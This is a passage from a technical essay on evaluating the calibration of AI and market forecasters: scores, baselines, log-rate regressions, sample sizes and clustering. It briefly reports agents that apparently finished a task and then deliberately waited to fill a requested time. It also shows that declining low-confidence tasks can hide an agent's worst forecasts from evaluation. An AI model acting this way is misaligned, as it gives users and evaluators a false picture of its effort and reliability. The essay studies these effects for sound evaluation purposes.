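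Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be poor guides to individual tasks. In the token study, the correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39. Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because token use varies between runs of the same task. The highest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many as others. Because a few very high runs pull up the average, an agent that correctly forecast its median use would seem to have guessed too low when scored against its average use.

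A range would express this uncertainty better than a single number, and would allow a test for overprecision. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task for a lower and upper limit on the tokens they still need, or the answer "impossible". It asks for the tightest range that still contains the true value, but its prompt doesn't specify how often the ranges should contain it. If 70 percent of the true values fell inside the ranges, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent was overprecise. Requesting 90 percent ranges would give the evaluator a target to compare that 70 percent against.

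### When the forecast changes the work

An agent's forecast of its own performance may affect that performance, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. An agent that has written "this will take 20 minutes" might treat 20 minutes as a target. The closest evidence comes from another part of *AgentTime*, in which user instructions specified how long agents should work. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times.

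The extra time often didn't improve the score, which was the same at the shortest and longest requested times for nearly two thirds of the tasks. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately waited. If agents treat their own time forecasts like these requests, a forecast could come true without being a good estimate of the time needed. Making the forecast in a separate session, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did, prevents this.

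An agent can also use its forecast of success to decide whether to attempt a task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet hard questions, and it got 28 percent right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it got 32 percent of the questions it chose to answer right, rising to 35 percent when it first reflected on its confidence and 39 percent when it reflected on effort. Other models gained less, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than with no reflection.

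Declining tasks is useful to the user but removes forecasts from the evaluation. If the agent from the task-length example refuses any task on which its confidence is below 0.5, all the four-hour tasks drop out. Its average error, with equal numbers of tasks at each length, then falls from +0.13 to +0.03. The agent is no better calibrated, but its worst forecasts no longer count. An evaluator can recover those forecasts by making the agent attempt the tasks it would have declined, as in the forced condition.

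### When the model changes

A newer model can be underconfident where its predecessor was overconfident, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If a new version of the agent has a half-life of four hours instead of one, its true success rate is 0.99 at five minutes, 0.84 at one hour and 0.50 at four hours. If its stated confidence is still 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40, its errors are −0.14, −0.19 and −0.10. It is therefore underconfident at all three lengths, including the long tasks on which the old version was overconfident.

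Such a change could happen quickly. METR estimated in March 2025 that the 50 percent time horizon doubled every 207 days. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take less than 14 months.

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence may not rise with its ability. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal tasks. On TBLite, this training raised the success rate from 42 to 55 percent, while stated confidence fell from 80 to 77 percent. Overconfidence fell by 16 points, 13 of which came from better performance. A model that improved much further without raising its confidence would eventually become underconfident.

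Corrections also go out of date. An evaluator who studied the old version of the invented agent would lower its one-hour forecasts from 0.65 to 0.50, which was exactly right for that version. Applying the same correction to the new version would worsen the error from −0.19 to −0.34.

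## Which scores should an evaluator report?

One proper score is enough to rank forecasters who answered the same questions. An evaluator who wants to know what is wrong with a forecaster, or whether to act on its probabilities, also needs its signed error, calibration and discrimination at each horizon and for each decay class. Some choices are trustworthy only if the evaluator makes them before seeing any outcomes.

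### A procedure

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and choose one main score to suit it. If the results might lead to calling a forecaster optimistic or pessimistic, list the desired outcomes now.
2. Admit questions by their scheduled deadlines, not by whether they have resolved.
3. Take forecasts at fixed lead times before the deadline.
4. Assign every question to a decay class before it resolves.
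5. For each horizon and class, report the number of questions, a proper score next to a baseline's score, the mean signed error, calibration and discrimination.
6. Pool the results last, and publish the weights.

Publicly registering the main score commits the evaluator to using it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, pre-registered two accuracy measures. One is the Brier score of the crowd's median when the forecast was made, minus the forecaster's own Brier score.

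Scoring forecasts at fixed lead times prevents a problem that *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes on Good Judgment Open. The site scores forecasters every day and carries their last forecast forward until they change it. Suppose an event has a 0.2 chance of happening within a year. Alice correctly forecasts 0.2 and never updates it. Bob forecasts 0.3 and lowers his forecast linearly to zero over the year. If the event doesn't happen, Bob's average Brier penalty is 0.03 and Alice's is 0.04, so Bob scores better even though his first forecast was worse. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the AI system afresh at every lead time.

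The baseline should match the horizon and the kind of question. In the simulated cities of Lee and colleagues, 23 of 24 models beat a constant forecast of 0.5 on mid-range questions, but only 17 beat a forecast equal to the average probability of matching questions at the same horizon in other cities. In their strategy game, no model beat the matching baseline on mid-range questions.

### Why pooling comes last

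Prediction markets are a large-scale example of what pooling can hide. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le grouped the Kalshi trades by subject, time to close and trade size, and fitted the slope-and-intercept correction described earlier to each group. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 percent, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

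Political prices between two days and a week before the close had a slope of 1.83, so a price of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.83, ignoring the intercept. Weather prices in the last hour had a slope of 0.69, which means they were too far from 0.5.

Even for a single subject and horizon, an overall slope can mislead by combining contracts that are calibrated differently. Political prices one to three hours before the close had a slope of 0.93, which looks slightly overconfident. But the slope was 1.81 for contracts about the Electoral College, 1.08 for those about the Trump administration and −0.14 for a small group about the Biden administration. Weighting trades by the number of contracts, instead of counting every trade equally, also raised the political slopes by an average of 0.33.

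Le recommends separating results by subject and horizon. But Le measures the horizon back from a contract's close, so any contracts that closed early because their event happened would bring back the selection problem described earlier.

### Separating level bias from differential decay

Mean signed errors for each class reveal differential decay, but their sizes change with the horizon. A different scale removes that dependence. The method below is derived from the constant-hazard formula and is not an established test for AI forecasters.

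Rearranging the formula, p = 1 − exp(−rate × t), and taking natural logarithms twice gives

log(−log(1 − p)) = log(rate) + log(t).

The evaluator applies this to both the forecast and the true probability, then subtracts. The time term cancels, which leaves

log-rate error = log(forecast rate / true rate).

An error in the rate therefore has the same size at every horizon. The next table compares the two scales for the two-speed forecaster, which uses a rate of 0.15 when the true rates are 0.5 and 0.05.

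| Events | Probability error at 1 month | Probability error at 12 months | Log-rate error at any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.25 | −0.16 | −1.20 |
| Slow | +0.09 | +0.38 | +1.10 |
| Average of the two | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.05 |

The average log-rate error, −0.05, measures level bias. The forecaster's rate is about 5 percent below the geometric mean of the two true rates. The gap between the classes, 2.30, measures the failure to allow for differential decay. Since exp(2.30) is about 10, the forecaster understates the ratio between the two rates by a factor of ten.

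Other faults produce different errors on this scale. A forecaster that doubles every rate has an error of +0.69 for both classes, so the gap is zero. The forecaster that uses rates of 0.3 and 0.08 has errors of −0.51 and +0.47, a gap of 0.98. When probabilities are too extreme, the error changes with the horizon. For the forecaster that doubles its log-odds, the error on slow events goes from −2.95 at one month to +0.43 at twenty-four months.

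The level bias still depends on the weights. If 80 percent of the questions are about fast events, the one-rate forecaster's average error becomes −0.74. The gap between the classes stays at 2.30 for any mix of questions.

Evaluators can estimate these errors by counting events. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, recommend comparing the number of events with the number expected from the forecast hazard over the time each case was observed. If an evaluator watches 100 fast events for one month, about 39.3 happen, and the waiting time across all 100 totals about 79 months. At a forecast rate of 0.15 per month, the expected number is 0.15 × 79, or about 11.8. The logarithm of 39.3 / 11.8 is 1.20, which is the fast events' error with its sign reversed. This method also works when observation stops early, as long as the reason for stopping is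 unrelated to the risk.

### A recalibration regression

A regression can estimate all the faults together:

log(−log(1 − P)) = a + b·x + c·class + d·log(t / t₀).

P is the true probability, and x is the forecast on the same scale, log(−log(1 − forecast)). The class variable is +½ for fast events and −½ for slow ones, and t₀ is a reference horizon, such as three months. The evaluator fits the equation to individual yes-or-no outcomes by maximum likelihood. Because the outcome is on the left, a positive value of a means that the forecasts are too low.

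| Coefficient | Ideal value | Meaning of a different value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | Level bias at the reference horizon, with rates too low if a is positive and too high if it is negative |
| b | 1 | Forecasts too spread out within a class and horizon if b is below 1, and too close together if it is above 1 |
| c | 0 | Too small a difference between fast and slow events if c is positive, and too large a difference if it is negative |
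| d | 0 | Probabilities that should rise more slowly with time than the forecasts do if d is negative, and faster if it is positive |

With b fixed at 1, the one-rate forecaster has a = 0.05, c = 2.30 and d = 0, and the forecaster that doubles every rate has a = −0.69, c = 0 and d = 0.

The evaluator should start with b fixed at 1, because the data may not be enough to estimate all four coefficients separately. If a forecaster gives every event of the same class and horizon the same probability, class and horizon determine x, and many combinations of b, c and d fit equally well. The evaluator can estimate the slope b only from differences between forecasts within the same class and horizon.

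Medical statisticians already use most of these parts. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces the log-odds version, with an intercept and a slope, to Cox in 1958. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the example of a heart disease model whose risk estimates for new patients were too high overall (an intercept of −1.04) and too extreme (a slope of 0.63). They warn that even an ideal intercept and slope don't guarantee that the whole calibration curve lies near the diagonal.

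The log-odds version is better for detecting probabilities that are too extreme in both directions, because changing its slope moves forecasts towards or away from 0.5. Changing b on the log-rate scale moves them towards or away from 0.63.

For survival forecasts, *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* fits only an intercept and a slope on the log-rate scale. Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index*, use the same scale for outcomes that another event can rule out, such as death from heart disease in a patient who may die of something else. Their method would suit questions about whether a candidate will be appointed to a job that might go to somebody else. They fit a curve rather than a straight line, and note that the evaluator has to check calibration separately at each time of interest.

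AI developers have also used class terms. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, not the meteorologist) describes the BLF agent discussed earlier. BLF's correction uses the same slope for every source of questions but a separate intercept for each, because a single correction moved well-calibrated extreme forecasts too far towards the middle. Recalibration made no significant difference to BLF, but it raised the Brier Index on dataset questions by 5.0 points for a plain language model that had been given rough base rates.

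### When hazards change

If the true hazard follows the Weibull curve described earlier for AI agents' tasks and the forecaster assumes a constant hazard, the coefficient d equals k − 1. With k = 0.6, d is −0.4, and a describes the level bias only at the reference horizon. *Prediction of Early Recurrence After Surgery for Liver Tumor (ERASL)* uses a medical model of this kind, with separate parameters for the overall risk, the effect of the predictors and the shape of the hazard.

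A single coefficient cannot describe a forecaster's error on an event whose probability jumps on a particular date. In the earlier debt-ceiling example, a forecaster that spread the risk evenly over the year would have a log-rate error of +2.7 at the end of November and zero a month later. The evaluator should estimate a separate error at each horizon for such events, or put these events in a separate class.

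Leaving out the classes can also make constant hazards look like falling ones. When the evaluator pools the fast and slow events, the one-rate forecaster's log-rate error rises from −0.51 at one month to +0.64 at twenty-four months. This rise makes the estimate of d nonzero, although no event's hazard changed. Differences in speed within a class have the same effect, so a nonzero d may mean only that the classes are too broad.

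Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite value on the log-odds scale. Le avoided the ends of the scale by leaving out prices below 0.05 or above 0.95. An evaluator of AI systems should report such forecasts separately instead of dropping them, because they may include the worst errors and may be most of the data, as they were in DeepSeek's forecasts for the cancer trials.

### How many questions are enough?

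The standard error of the mean signed error is the standard deviation of forecast minus outcome, divided by the square root of the number of questions. For typical Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.20, that standard deviation is about 0.43. With 200 independent questions at one horizon, the standard error is 0.43 / √200, or about 0.03, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.06 either way.

That is enough to detect the two-speed forecaster's errors of −0.08 at one month and +0.11 at twelve months. An evaluator would need about 1,700 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of 0.03 at the 5 percent significance level.

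Dividing the questions into classes leaves fewer in each but can make the faults easier to detect. With 200 one-month questions, the overall error of −0.08 is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 100 of those questions in each class, the error is 5.2 standard errors from zero for fast events and 4.2 for slow ones, because the two classes' errors no longer cancel.

The standard error of a log-rate error is roughly one over the square root of the number of events that happen, so that number matters more than the number of questions. The 39 fast events that happen in the first month give a standard error of 0.16, but only about five of 100 slow events happen, which gives 0.45. The gap of 2.30 would still be clear, but the gap of 0.98 for the forecaster with rates of 0.3 and 0.08 would be only about two standard errors from zero.

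A full calibration curve needs far more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and consider it reasonable to report only the intercept and slope when there are fewer. At one month, the two-speed set would need about 900 questions to reach 200 events, and the slow class alone would need about 4,100.

### Questions that share a fate

These calculations assume independent questions. Ten questions about the same war may all turn on one ceasefire, so they provide much less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of the errors for every pair of questions in the same group. If each group has m questions and their errors have a correlation of r, the usual standard error grows by a factor of about

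√(1 + (m − 1) × r).

Suppose the 200 questions come from 40 news stories with five questions each, and r is 0.3. The factor is √2.2, or 1.48, so the standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.044. The evaluator has the equivalent of 91 independent questions.

The correction can be much larger. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. In Le's market data, standard errors clustered by event were about 50 times as large as those that treated every trade as independent. With the clustered errors, roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups of trades turned out to be noise.

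Forecasts of one event at several lead times belong in the same cluster, and so do an AI system's repeated answers to the same question. Repetition reduces only the random variation in the system's answers. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 0.01 to a total variance of about 0.19, so even unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of the mean signed error by only about 5 percent.

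Clustering by event can't correct for a shock that affects nearly every question. Paleka and colleagues cite forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depended on the same presidential election. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had an even chance of scoring very well. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event can decide all the results.

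Comparing two forecasters takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. The evaluator calculates the difference between their scores on each question, then the standard error of the average difference. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, this standard error is about a third of what it would be if the forecasters answered separate sets of questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

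### Matching the score to the question

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to report | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecaster is better? | Difference in Brier or logarithmic score on shared questions | Comparing forecasts made at different times |
| Does it have skill? | Improvement on a base rate for the same horizon and class | Using a baseline that is too easy, such as always 0.5 |
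| Are its probabilities too high? | Mean signed error by horizon and class | Letting opposite errors cancel |
| Is it optimistic? | Mean signed error, with the sign flipped for unwelcome events | Choosing the desired outcomes afterwards |
| Does 0.7 mean 70 percent? | Calibration intercept and slope, and a curve if there are enough data | Reading chance gaps in small bins as faults |
| Can it tell likely events from unlikely ones? | Area under the ROC curve at one horizon | Mixing horizons, which inflates the result |
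| Does it allow for different speeds? | Gap in log-rate error between decay classes | Assigning classes after the outcomes |
| Should a user act on it? | Gains and losses at the user's own threshold | Assuming that the result holds at other thresholds |

### One score or a profile?

An evaluator who wants to rank forecasters has strong reasons to report a single proper score. It combines calibration and discrimination, rewards honest forecasts, and leaves less room for picking a favourable result. An evaluator who tests five statistics at four horizons for three classes runs 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance even if the forecaster were perfect.

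Some parts of a profile can also favour the worse forecaster. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 0.10 to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.005 to each of the other 95. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, but ranking by calibration would put the first ahead, even though that forecaster knew nothing about the candidates.

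Reporting a single score still involves choices, though they are less visible. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many proper scores and no obvious way to choose between them. The mix of questions also affects the result. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster, with no skill on the rare events, improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 and gets about 0.10 overall. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher even if the user cares only about rare disasters.

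Deciding whether to deploy a model takes more than a ranking. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict heart disease over ten years. The models' discrimination was almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man with a predicted risk above 20 percent, they would treat 110 men in 1,000 using the first model and 206 using the second. A Brier score would penalise the overestimate, but it wouldn't show doctors that using the second model would nearly double the number of men they treat.

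Wang and colleagues report calibration error alongside the Brier Index in their benchmark for a similar reason. A forecaster with a good score may still be too overconfident for users to rely on its probabilities when weighing costs.

An evaluator who doesn't know which decisions users will make can plot the gain or loss relative to a constant forecast at every threshold from 0 to 1, instead of trying every possible score. Each threshold has a V-shaped score, which corresponds to a choice between two actions that switches at that probability. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the worst loss relative to a constant forecast, over all bounded proper scores, is at most twice the worst loss over these V-shaped scores.

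Evaluators should rank forecasters by a single score chosen in advance, and use the profile to explain the ranking, correct the forecasts and decide where to rely on them. If the profile shows an unexpected fault, they should test for it on new questions before reporting it.

### Who chooses the classes?

An evaluator could choose decay classes to support a conclusion. Someone who tried ten unrelated ways of sorting the questions would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference, even if the forecaster had no fault.

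The evaluator should fix the classes before the questions resolve, so that it can't sort questions by outcome. It should also fix them before seeing the forecasts, or it could put questions with low forecasts in the fast class and those with high forecasts in the slow one. A mechanical rule is safest, such as calling an event fast if similar past events took a median of less than three months. Wang and colleagues follow the same principle by setting the numerical thresholds in their questions with a fixed formula that uses only values published before the forecast date.

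If there is no past record, two people who don't know the forecasts or outcomes can sort the questions independently, and the evaluator can publish how often they agree. Honest sorting mistakes usually hide differential decay rather than create a false appearance of it. In the two-speed example, if a fifth of the events in each class belong in the other, the gap in log-rate error at one month falls from 2.30 to 1.14.

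After the questions resolve, the evaluator can check whether events in the fast class happened sooner, but shouldn't move any of them to another class. The evaluator can then use a permutation test to check whether the gap between classes could be due to chance. This involves shuffling the class labels many times among groups of related questions, keeping each group together, and counting how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Publishing each question with its class, forecasts and outcome lets critics repeat the analysis with their own classes.
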